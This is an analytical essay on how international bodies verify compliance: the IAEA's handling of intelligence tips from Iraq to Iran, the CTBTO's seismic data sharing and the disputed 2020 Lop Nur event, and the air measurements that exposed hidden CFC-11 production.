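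The programme came to light after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, when the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. American intelligence and an Iraqi engineer who had defected helped them decide where to look. That June, inspectors photographed lorries carrying away uranium enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, wrote in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) that the war's aftermath had highlighted the limits of safeguards.

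National intelligence had not done much better. According to the US Air Force's survey of the war, planners had two nuclear targets on their list when the bombing began, and inspectors later found more than twenty sites. Inspectors had missed the extent of Iraq's nuclear program because they looked only where Iraq allowed them to. The intelligence services could look anywhere, but they did not expect Iraq to use an enrichment method that the United States had largely abandoned after the Second World War. The two groups uncovered the program only by working together.

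Hans Blix, then the agency's Director General, told the Board in December 1991 that an agency relying only on what officials in Baghdad told it would be a "paper tiger". According to *IAEA Verification Activities* (Maslov and Ustinov, 2020), Blix wanted the agency to accept information from any source, including intelligence services. He acknowledged that governments might have ulterior motives for supplying it, but thought ignoring it would be a bigger mistake than relying on it unconditionally. Two specialists working directly under him would receive the material and advise him on whether to use it.

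Western governments supported the plan. The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, feared that the agency would become another Interpol, acting on the word of national intelligence services. In February 1992 the Board compromised. It confirmed that the agency could seek more information and visit more places, and that the agency should check whether a country's declaration was complete as well as correct. The Board did not adopt Blix's call for all members to hand over what they knew about violations.

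Inspectors soon used the new approach in North Korea. In 1992 its government declared that it had extracted plutonium once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors took samples from the plant, and their chemistry did not match this account. The plutonium seemed to have come from at least three separate operations, so North Korea probably had more of it than it had admitted. Waste from the plant could have settled the matter, but North Korea had not declared any waste store of the right age.

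American satellite photographs showed two likely storage sites near the plant and North Korea's attempts to disguise them. Blix asked for a special inspection, a rarely used procedure for visiting undeclared sites. North Korea refused, calling the sites military and unrelated to its nuclear work. In February 1993 the agency showed the photographs to the Board in a closed meeting. Board members could see for themselves why the inspectors wanted to dig there, and they backed the request.

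The combination worked well for detection. The inspectors' samples showed that something was missing, and satellite photographs suggested where it might be. Because the agency's own laboratory results pointed to the same gap, a suspicious government would have found it harder to dismiss the photographs as an American invention.

It worked less well as enforcement. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. Its government seems to have preferred an international crisis to letting inspectors take samples from two waste sites. The Board found the country in non-compliance in April, but the Security Council only urged it to comply. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the plant but postponed the special inspection, which never took place. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

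### The Niger documents and the UNSCOM affair

The intelligence on North Korea was good, but in 2003 the IAEA had to deal with poor intelligence on Iraq. The American and British governments were arguing that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, partly on the grounds that it had sought uranium from Africa. The agency asked to see the evidence in December 2002, and in February 2003 the United States handed over documents about a supposed sale of uranium by Niger.

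The agency's staff soon spotted mistakes that anyone could have found with a search engine. One letter, dated 2000, bore the signature of a foreign minister who had left office more than ten years earlier. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix, told the Security Council that the documents were "not authentic". He added that three months of inspections had produced no evidence that Iraq had revived its programme. The British government replied that its own claim rested on other intelligence. Less than two weeks later the United States and its allies invaded, and they found no revived programme.

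The agency had publicly contradicted its largest funder just before the war. It could do so because it had the documents and its inspectors were in Iraq to compare them with what they found there. But its finding could not stop a government that had already decided to go to war.

A second inspectorate, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), was less successful at staying independent of national governments. The Security Council created it in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Unlike the IAEA, UNSCOM had to borrow most of what it needed. Governments lent it experts and kept paying their salaries, and the United States lent it a spy plane. Iraqi units were moving weapons documents ahead of the inspectors, so UNSCOM also began listening to their radio traffic, with equipment and help from several governments.

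The same Iraqi organisations that hid the documents also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States wanted to overthrow. Anyone eavesdropping to find out where the files were being moved might therefore also learn where he was. In January 1999 *The Washington Post* and *The Boston Globe* reported that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's security services. American officials said they had been helping UNSCOM at its request. In March the *Post* reported that the United States had also planted its own listening equipment among UNSCOM's without telling UNSCOM.

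Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, partly as an excuse for obstructing them. The reports showed that the accusation had a basis in fact, which made UNSCOM very difficult to defend. Its inspectors had left in December 1998, just before four days of American and British bombing, and never returned. A year later the Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission whose staff were on the UN's payroll. Blix, who came out of retirement to lead it, insisted that intelligence should flow in one direction, towards the inspectors.

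Weapons inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002. During those four years, intelligence services had to estimate from outside what Iraq was doing, and in October 2002 most of the American agencies judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The agencies, which had missed a real programme before 1991, were wrong again. The lack of inspectors was not the only reason for this second mistake, but a few months of inspections were enough to cast serious doubt on the agencies' judgement. By using the earlier inspectors' access to collect intelligence, the United States had helped to bring down the body that could have corrected its agencies' mistake.

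### Keeping secrets in order to learn them

A government that knows about a secret weapons plant often has good reasons to keep quiet. In 1978 the United States had clear indications that Pakistan had misled it about a nuclear weapons programme. A draft of *Secrets in Global Governance*, by the political scientists Carnegie and Carson, describes how American officials withheld the information even though they recognised that making it public would help other countries to stop Pakistan.

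*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019, *American Journal of Political Science*) seeks to explain how governments decide whether to expose a violator. Other governments may respond to exposure by joining in pressing or punishing the violator. But exposure may also reveal how the informed government found out, and the violator and others can then change their behaviour. A dilemma arises only when both the benefit and the harm are substantial. Leaving out the sensitive details does not solve it, because without them others have little reason to believe the accusation.

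Disclosing intelligence has done this kind of damage before. After President Kennedy published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, the CIA concluded that the disclosures had damaged its ability to collect intelligence. Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* describes a case from the former Yugoslavia. After Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, Serbian leaders sent people back to destroy the graves and scatter the evidence.

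Carnegie and Carson propose that an international body can ease the dilemma if it can keep secrets. A government with evidence of a violation shows it only to the body, whose specialists test it, combine it with other information and publish only their conclusion. Other governments can trust that conclusion more than an accusation from the government that supplied the evidence, and the violator learns less about how it was caught.

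Carnegie and Carson tested this on the IAEA, using new data on when governments disclosed intelligence to the agency and an analysis of every known case of nuclear proliferation. The files they deposited with their data include documents from the CIA, the US National Archives and the IAEA. They found that after the agency strengthened its ability to protect intelligence, governments shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

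The first result is easier to believe because it follows directly from the incentives. The second is harder to interpret because other things changed around the time the agency tightened its security in the 1990s. The Cold War had just ended, the discovery in Iraq had caused alarm, and the Additional Protocol arrived in 1997, the same year the Board approved the agency's confidentiality rules. Any of these might have discouraged secret plants, and there have been too few proliferation cases for statistics to fully separate the causes. The number of *suspected* plants also depends on what intelligence services look for and how well governments hide things. However, more sharing should at first have produced more suspicion, which makes a fall in that number more impressive.

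The protections are quite ordinary. The IAEA says staff see sensitive papers only if their duties require it. The safeguards department keeps its computers on a separate network and its classified papers in safes. Everyone signs a confidentiality promise that still applies after they leave.

When a government doesn't share its intelligence, inspectors can lose the chance to examine a site, as happened in Syria. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert that Israel and the United States believed to be a secret reactor. The agency received the American evidence only in April 2008. By the time inspectors arrived that June, Syria had bulldozed the site and built over it, so they could not inspect the reactor itself. They still found uranium particles, and in 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance.

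Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that sharing intelligence is critical to verifying arms control agreements but creates risks for both the intelligence services and the inspectors. Secrecy also removes a protection from a nested design, because outsiders cannot check how the IAEA weighs a secret tip, just as they could not check the World Bank's rankings. The government that supplied the tip keeps a copy, so the agency cannot easily suppress it, but a country that the agency treats unfairly may never see the evidence against it. The system for detecting nuclear tests avoids this problem by giving all members the raw data, but such a system could not handle a spy's report.

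### The objection that rivals choose the targets

Maslov and Ustinov were Russian diplomats in Vienna, writing in a personal capacity. They accept that the agency should be able to look at third-party information but argue that governments can use it to settle political scores. They say almost all the Board's findings of non-compliance were based on such information. They list six countries found non-compliant up to 2020: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Romania looks like an exception, since its new government reported what its communist predecessor had done.

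They propose that the agency use third-party information, in planning inspections and in drawing conclusions, only if it is ready to defend that information in an open discussion among its members. Western governments have dismissed this as "micromanagement". Iran went further than this proposal in 2020, when the agency asked to visit two undeclared sites. It replied that papers based on "fabricated information" from intelligence services did not entitle the agency to ask or oblige Iran to answer.

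These complaints have some basis. In November 2012 someone leaked to the Associated Press a graph that supposedly showed Iranian calculations about a nuclear explosion, and physicists soon pointed out a serious error in it. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), an American think tank, warned that the agency's technical and political credibility would suffer if it failed to vet such material rigorously.

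Yukiya Amano, Director General from 2009 to 2019, answered that the agency took no information at face value and used its own expertise to reach its own assessment. The agency's rejection of the Niger documents supports his claim, since its most powerful member had supplied them, and so does its admission that some tips have lacked credibility.

Amano's answer deals with false tips, but a rival can also bias the agency with true ones. If a government reports only its rivals' violations, every finding can be correct while its allies' violations go undetected. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that governments can turn the "spigot" of information on and off to influence who comes under scrutiny. None of the six countries on the list was a formal ally of the United States when it broke the rules, while South Korea, which was an ally, escaped a finding. This does not prove bias, because the six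 cases also include the most serious secret programmes known among the treaty's members. But the agency's vetting could not correct such a bias, because it starts only once a tip has arrived.

The Russian remedy would make the problem worse in one respect. If the agency had to defend every tip in front of all its members, including the suspect, sharing intelligence would again risk exposure, and governments would share less. The demand is more reasonable for drawing conclusions than for planning inspections, because a false tip that leads to an inspection usually causes only a wasted visit and some ill feeling, while a false conclusion can lead to sanctions. The agency already largely addresses the objection about conclusions by using tips as leads and basing its conclusions on its own samples. Getting tips from more governments with different adversaries would be a better way to reduce the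 bias in who gets inspected. Commercial satellite photographs also help a little, since the agency can buy them without asking any government.

### Iran, from the stolen archive to the closed sites

In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a Tehran warehouse and stole an archive of documents on Iran's past nuclear weapons work. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu revealed the theft on television that April, a few days before the United States withdrew from the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme. Israel gave material from the archive to the IAEA. Israel has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and most people believe it has nuclear weapons, so it was accusing Iran of breaking rules it does not accept for itself.

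*Coercive Disclosure* (Riemer and Sobelman, 2019), written by two former members of Israel's military intelligence, describes the announcement as part of a wider Israeli practice of publishing secrets to put pressure on opponents. Israel also put pressure on the IAEA. In September 2018 Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly that the IAEA had not asked Iran a single question about the archive, and showed photographs of what he called a "secret atomic warehouse". Amano replied that the IAEA sent inspectors to sites only when needed.

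Inspectors visited the warehouse early the next year and took samples, which contained particles of processed uranium. Iran refused the inspectors access to two other places for months. In June 2020 the Board called on Iran to let them in. It was the Board's first resolution on safeguards to go to a vote in almost ten years, and Russia and China voted against it. Iran agreed that summer, and inspectors found uranium particles at both sites. The agency had used the disputed papers to decide where to look, but the case against Iran now also rested on samples that the agency had collected and analysed itself.

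On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance. Its resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), cites Iran's failure to give technically credible explanations for the particles or to say where the nuclear material and contaminated equipment had gone. The Board adopted it by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025).

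Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States later joined. The strikes lasted twelve days and destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The Board had found that Iran failed to cooperate and to account for old nuclear material, but not that it was building a bomb. Rafael Grossi, the Director General, said within days that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. A finding of non-compliance allows the Board to report a country to the Security Council and does not authorise an attack. But the timing made it easy for Iran to present the inspectors as accomplices.

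On the day of the Board's vote, Iran had also told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Seventeen months later, Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

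In autumn 2025 Iran and the agency had an agreement on how to resume inspections at the bombed sites. Iran cancelled it after the Board passed another critical resolution that November (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). In February 2026 a new war began between Iran and the United States and Israel. The Board stated in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of United Nations* (2026) that by June the agency could no longer verify even that Iran had diverted none of its previously declared material to weapons.

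On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) gives the vote as 23 in favour, 3 against and 8 abstaining, with one country unable to vote because it owed the agency money. Sanctions were unlikely to follow, because Russia and China can veto them.

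Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, called the resolution a "political tool" and said that continuing military operations made inspections impossible. Another Iranian official complained that Iran's enemies had attacked its inspected plants and then used the resulting disruption as a pretext to condemn it. That November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany responded that, according to Grossi, no technical reason prevented access and inspectors were ready to return (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). In the previous three months, inspectors in Iran had inspected only Bushehr, an undamaged power station.

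Danger to inspectors is a good reason to postpone a visit, but it does not explain why Iran has not told the agency, even by letter, what happened to its enriched uranium. Iranian officials may fear that anything they tell the agency will reach the people choosing targets. The agency's confidentiality rules are supposed to prevent this, but Iranians who remember UNSCOM would be slow to rely on them.

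### What intelligence can replace

When inspectors are shut out, intelligence services can still find nuclear sites, which is what they have always done best. American, British and French intelligence identified a secret enrichment plant inside a mountain near the Iranian city of Qom. Iran declared the plant in 2009 after realising it had been discovered, and inspectors then put it under safeguards. Satellites can also show tunnelling or the construction of a new plant, and intelligence services can track purchases and intercept messages.

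They are much less able to account for material. Before the strikes Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. Grossi has said that this could be enough for up to ten bombs. The uranium would fit in a few lorries. A photograph of a lorry outside a tunnel does not show what the lorry is carrying, how much the cargo weighs or how enriched it is. A well-placed spy might know, but a government would hesitate to publish the spy's report for fear of exposing the source.

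Even correct intelligence might convince few people. The governments that know most about Iran's nuclear sites are the ones that bombed them, and they would have to persuade countries that remember the claims about Iraq in 2003. The agency's vetting would normally help, but its specialists would have little fresh evidence of their own to compare with a tip. The North Korean case depended on laboratory samples as well as photographs. Inspectors have not been in North Korea since 2009. The agency still studies satellite images of nuclear plants there, but estimates of how many weapons the country has vary widely.

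Intelligence services also answer to the governments they serve. After the strikes of June 2025, an early US Defense Intelligence Agency assessment suggested that the strikes had set Iran's programme back by only a few months, while President Trump maintained that they had obliterated it. In August the administration dismissed the agency's director, citing a loss of confidence. Whatever the full reasons, the head of a national intelligence agency is much less protected than the IAEA's Director General, whom no single government can dismiss.

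Intelligence is even less useful for clearing a country of suspicion. A service that finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place, and a government has little incentive to announce that its rival is keeping its promises. If Iran has built nothing since June 2025, probably only inspectors could convince other governments of that.

Accounting for the enriched uranium becomes harder the longer inspectors are kept out. Seals and cameras let inspectors trust an earlier count without repeating it, but they have had no seal or camera records of this uranium for a year and a half. If they return and find less than 441 kilograms, they will have to work out whether the rest is under the rubble or somewhere else.

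## Nuclear tests: a central data service that leaves the verdict to states

The body that monitors for nuclear explosions sends the same raw measurements to every member state, including any suspected of a test, and lets each decide what happened. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, keeps the tips it receives from governments secret.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, however small. It is not yet in force because 44 named states must ratify it and nine of those ratifications are missing. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), published by the German foreign policy institute SWP, explains that India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, that China, the United States, Israel, Iran and Egypt signed without ratifying, and that Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO)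 in Vienna runs the monitoring network provisionally.

### From a tremor to a bulletin

The network has four kinds of station. Seismic stations record waves that an underground explosion sends through rock. Hydroacoustic stations listen for sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations measure sound in the air too low for people to hear. Radionuclide stations filter the air for radioactive material. Only radionuclide stations can prove that an explosion was nuclear, but the wind may take weeks to carry the material to them. Radioactive xenon reached a station in Japan 55 days after North Korea's test in February 2013. In February 2026, CTBTO (2026) counted 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337.

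The stations send their recordings to the International Data Centre, also in Vienna. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, describes how the centre processes the seismic recordings. Software compares the signal's strength over a short window with its average over a longer one, and flags a sudden rise as the possible arrival of a seismic wave. It then searches the globe for a place and time that would explain the arrivals at several stations. After three rounds, analysts correct the automatic list and add events that the software missed. The resulting Reviewed Event Bulletin gives each event's time, location and magnitude.

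Member governments receive the bulletins and the recordings through their own national data centres. According to the CTBTO, its head, Robert Floyd, has visited China's centre and several of the network's stations in China. A national centre can run its own software on the recordings and add data from stations outside the network. Stations sign their data digitally, so a recipient can tell whether anyone has altered it in transit. The treaty's protocol leaves the final judgement on the nature of any event to the member states. The staff in Vienna can help a government interpret a signal, but they do not declare that a country has tested a bomb.

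### North Korea's test of September 2017

The ground shook at North Korea's test site at 03:30 UTC on 3 September 2017. The CTBTO first put the magnitude at 5.8, and its head at the time, Lassina Zerbo, spoke only of an unusual seismic event. A few hours later, North Korea announced that it had exploded a hydrogen bomb.

National institutions made their own estimates. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, also measured a magnitude of 5.8 and calculated a yield equivalent to 120 kilotons of TNT, eight times that of the Hiroshima bomb. It published its recording beside those the same Norwegian station had made of the five earlier North Korean tests, so that readers could compare them. *North Korea's Underground Nuclear Tests Are Reactivating Dormant Earthquake Fault Lines* (Phelan, 2026) reports that the US Geological Survey put the magnitude at 6.3. The CTBTO's analysts later raised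 their estimate to 6.1.

Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, even a rise of 0.3 roughly doubles the estimated yield. The conversion also depends on assumptions about the rock and the depth of the bomb. Japan's defence ministry first estimated 70 kilotons and raised this to 160 within days, citing the CTBTO's revisions, while NORSAR eventually settled on about 250. Yet no government seriously doubted that North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon. Eight days after the explosion, the UN Security Council, including China and Russia, voted unanimously for new sanctions. The lack of an official verdict did no harm, because the explosion was enormous and North Korea was publicly claiming credit for it.

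### The tremors of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals had expired the day before DiNanno spoke.

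The CTBTO responded within hours that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at the time of the alleged test, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this (CTBTO, 2026). China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and said the United States was fabricating a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries.

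On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from China's test site at Lop Nur, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 UTC. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes Yeaw as seeing "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) notes that the station belongs to the CTBTO's network. The same day, Floyd confirmed that the network had detected two very small events twelve seconds apart, but said that nobody could confidently assess their cause from these data alone.

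Floyd's two statements are compatible, because the first covered only events that looked like a nuclear test and the second covered any event. But someone who read only the first would have been unlikely to guess that a station had recorded something at the alleged time. The CTBTO declined to give a verdict, but it still had to choose its words, and its first statement sounded rather like a finding that no test had taken place.

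NORSAR examined the signal independently and published its findings two days later. The compressional waves, which push and pull the rock, were strong compared with the shear waves, which move it from side to side. Explosions tend to produce that pattern, but an earthquake can too, especially when only one good station has recorded it. NORSAR could not "confirm or refute" the allegation. Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst quoted in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026), thought that a few tonnes of ordinary explosive could have caused the shaking. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, found that photographs of the site neither supported nor disproved the American claim.

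SWP goes further than the seismologists. It describes two distinct explosions that resemble neither earthquakes nor typical mining blasts, and suggests that the second signal came from the collapse of an underground cavern in which China had set off the bomb. The CTBTO's published coordinates fit this poorly, because they put the two events about 60 kilometres apart and a cavern should collapse where the bomb went off. The signal was so weak that the locations are probably too imprecise to rule out a collapse, and they do little to support one.

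### Why a small explosion is hard to judge

The CTBTO says its network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. It often detects much smaller events, but identifying their cause is harder. In February 2022 a magnitude 4.8 event occurred near Lop Nur. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, compared its waves with older recordings and found that they looked more like the region's past earthquakes than like China's past tests. The ground motion in 2020 was roughly a hundred times weaker, so there was far less to compare.

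The centre's reviewed bulletin also tends to omit small events. Kitov estimates that for this part of China it is complete only above about magnitude 4. On 22 June 2020 it listed one event in the region, at 10:38, which was too strong to be the alleged test. It did not list the tremors at 09:18, but they were in the recordings, which anyone with access could search years later.

Software can detect weaker events by searching for waves that match the recording of a known event nearby, rather than for a jump in signal strength. This lowers the detection threshold about tenfold. Kitov applied this method to three days of data around the alleged test and found thirty candidate events, most of them at times of day that suggested mining or other industry. Kitov did not examine the disputed signal itself because he did not yet know the alleged time, but the result suggests that the region has many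 sources of small tremors other than nuclear tests.

A government can also make a large explosion look small by setting off the bomb in the middle of a big enough cavity, so that much less of the energy reaches the surrounding rock as seismic waves. DiNanno accused China of using this technique, called decoupling. According to a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which Liang summarises, the most effective case on record was in salt and reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70. The report expected a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock, such as the granite at Lop Nur.

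SWP applies these factors to the State Department's estimate that the signal corresponded to 10 tonnes of TNT, which gives a true yield of 200 to 400 tonnes. It then argues that so large a yield strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, since the experiments the treaty permits are much weaker. This argument is circular because the larger figure depends on already assuming that China hid an explosion in a cavity. Without that assumption, the signal could be explained by a 10-tonne explosion, or possibly an earthquake.

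Decoupling is not easy either. Kitov calculates that hiding a one-kiloton explosion would take a cavity about 20 metres in radius, and radioactive gas might still leak through cracks in hard rock. The United States evidently takes decoupling seriously. Singh (2026) reports in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* that the country set off chemical explosives underground in September 2026 to improve its detection of decoupled tests.

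A country could learn a limited but useful amount from tests below the threshold. The National Academies thought that explosions under 100 tonnes could help with safety tests and simple low-yield weapons, and that explosions between 100 tonnes and a kiloton could help improve a warhead's design. The threshold therefore matters most for countries that already have experienced weapons designers. A test like North Korea's in 2017 would be extremely difficult to hide.

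### What members gain and lose

Sharing the recordings makes it very hard for anyone in Vienna to falsify a result, a check that the managers of the World Bank's *Doing Business* report did not face. If an official removed an explosion from the bulletin, dozens of governments would still have the evidence, and some of them would be hostile to the country the official was protecting.

It also restrains accusers. The United States based its public case on a station whose data Norwegian seismologists could check, and within two days they had publicly described the evidence as inconclusive. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether the United States had other intelligence. If it has, other countries cannot assess it, but they at least know what the seismic evidence can establish.

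Members can check only what the stations send, however, and each station stands on some government's territory. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test range killed five nuclear specialists. The explosion released radioactivity, though it was not a nuclear test, and within days several Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data to Vienna. Russia could interrupt the data but not without others noticing, and Zerbo made the gap public. A Russian deputy foreign minister replied that supplying such data was voluntary. Some of the stations later resumed and sent what was missing.

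A government can also withhold better evidence from the shared data. The China Earthquake Administration's large network of seismometers is mostly closed to foreigners. The geophysicist Paul Richards told Science that Chinese seismologists "surely" have data that could help to settle the question, and suggested encouraging China to share them. China would have good reason to share the data if they supported its denial, but even an innocent government may refuse for the sake of secrecy. Outside experts may be wary of pursuing the matter in China. Valerio and McCarthy (2026), in *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months*, report that an American seismologist, Youlin Chen, has been detained there on spying charges since November 2024.

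The argument for withholding a verdict is that the CTBTO depends on China, Russia and the United States to host stations and pay contributions, and a staff finding against any of them would give that government a motive to stop. The drawback is that ministers never receive a finding they must either accept or openly reject. After Floyd's second statement, the United States maintained its accusation and China still denied it.

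A power to issue verdicts would probably have changed little in this dispute, because an honest verdict would have been that nobody knew. The lack of a central verdict would do the most harm if the stations clearly recorded a test that the responsible government denied. That has not happened since the network began operating, as North Korea announced all six of its tests.

The treaty provides for on-site inspections to investigate doubtful signals. Inspectors could detect a hidden cavity by measuring gravity or electrical resistance at the surface, and air and soil samples might contain radioactive traces. A member would have to request the inspection, and at least 30 of the 51 governments on the treaty's executive council would have to approve it, so the suspected state could not block it alone. But no inspection can take place until the treaty enters into force. In Kommersant's *Меня тревожит,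 когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), an interview published in November, Floyd said that about 250 experts from more than sixty countries, including Russia, were rehearsing an inspection in Namibia, with an invented test and no nuclear material.

The nuclear powers could allow some checks now. Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by the group's director, Daryl Kimball, calls for voluntary measures at the old test sites to show that current work there is permitted. The Biden administration invited Chinese and Russian observers to the American site in Nevada, but both declined.

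The network's finances are a more immediate worry. In August 2026 SWP reported that the United States had not yet paid its contribution for the year. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) describes the European Union's concern about arrears and a budget with no nominal growth, which has to cover both running and repairing the CTBTO's stations. National data centres can check the CTBTO's analysis, but they rely heavily on the same stations. If those stations failed, some countries could fall back on their own seismometers, but many smaller ones would lose most of their ability to monitor tests independently.

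## Ozone: how independent measurement networks exposed hidden CFC-11 production

Russia could interrupt data about nuclear tests because some monitoring stations are on its territory. The gases that damage the ozone layer are harder to hide, because the wind carries them to other countries and eventually around the world. In 2018 scientists working mainly from remote stations found signs that someone was making large quantities of CFC-11, a banned gas, although governments were reporting almost no production.

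### Reported production and measured air

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, release chlorine there, which destroys ozone. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every country has joined, governments agreed to stop making CFCs, with a final deadline of 2010.

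Each government reports its own country's production every year, and the Protocol has no inspectorate like the IAEA's. In *With CFC-11 Success Comes a Time to Reflect (Pt.II)*, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, points out that governments do not always know what happens within their borders. The group argues that only measurements of the air can show whether the reports are true.

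Two networks supply most of the global measurements. One is run by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), and the other is the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), a collaboration between research institutes in several countries. Scientists in both networks often compare their readings, and they can publish without asking the Protocol's members for permission.

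Panels of experts then assess the evidence for governments. The Scientific Assessment Panel covers the atmosphere and publishes a major assessment every four years. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) describes this assessment as "direct scientific input" to the Protocol. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel covers industry. Governments can ask either panel for extra reports, but they do not approve the science panel's text line by line, as they do at the IPCC. Governments meet every year to decide what to do.

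### A decline that slowed

Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly to make the rigid foam that insulates buildings and refrigerators. Old foam leaks the gas for decades. Scientists expected the amount of CFC-11 in the air to fall faster and faster as the gas left in the foam, known as the "bank", ran down.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 was falling more slowly than before. It fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. All three of NOAA's measurement systems recorded the change.

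Scientists can roughly estimate CFC-11 emissions from the gas's concentration. Sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroys CFC-11 slowly, so it lasts about 57 years on average. The atmosphere held roughly 5.3 million tonnes in 2016, which means about 92,000 tonnes should have disappeared that year. The concentration fell by only one part per trillion, or about 23,000 tonnes. Emissions must have replaced the other 69,000 tonnes or so.

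Montzka and colleagues did this more carefully, with a simple model of how air moves between the two hemispheres and the upper atmosphere. They estimated emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year for 2014–2016, up from 54,000 for 2002–2012. The increase was 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 5,000, even though reported production had been close to zero since 2006.

The weak point in this calculation is the rate at which CFC-11 is destroyed. If winds carried less of it to the upper atmosphere for a few years, its concentration would fall more slowly even if nobody was producing any. Montzka left this possibility open in the titles of two talks on the slowdown at scientific meetings in 2016. For the 2018 paper, the team ran more detailed simulations using weather records and found that changes in the winds might account for as much as half of the apparent increase in emissions.

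But the winds could not explain all of it. Most emissions come from the Northern Hemisphere, and air takes time to cross the equator, so the north normally has slightly more CFC-11 than the south. That difference had grown by 50%, and none of the simulations with constant emissions reproduced the growth. The observatory on Mauna Loa in Hawaii, which receives air from eastern Asia in autumn, provided another clue. Other industrial gases had risen and fallen together there every autumn since 2009, but CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them only after 2012.

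Montzka and colleagues also considered whether old foam could be responsible. The CFC-11 stored in it would have had to escape at twice the earlier rate, which seemed improbable. They expected any surge from demolished buildings to start in the developed countries that had used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, but emissions in the United States were falling. They concluded that someone was probably making new CFC-11 and not reporting it.

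### From eastern Asia to eastern China

Readings from Hawaii could trace the emissions to eastern Asia but not to a particular factory. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaigning organisation, talked to companies that made foam. In July 2018, less than two months after the scientific paper appeared, EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) reported evidence that eighteen companies in ten Chinese provinces were using CFC-11. Executives said this was common in the industry. Laboratory tests later confirmed CFC-11 in foam samples that some of the companies had provided.

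EIA calculated that this practice could explain most of the new emissions. This estimate is less certain than EIA's evidence that particular companies used the gas, because it relies on what executives said about the industry, and people who break a rule have an incentive to claim that everyone else does too. *The New York Times* also investigated Chinese factories. UN Environment (2018) responded to both investigations by calling for decisive action against illegal production and for more research into other possible causes.

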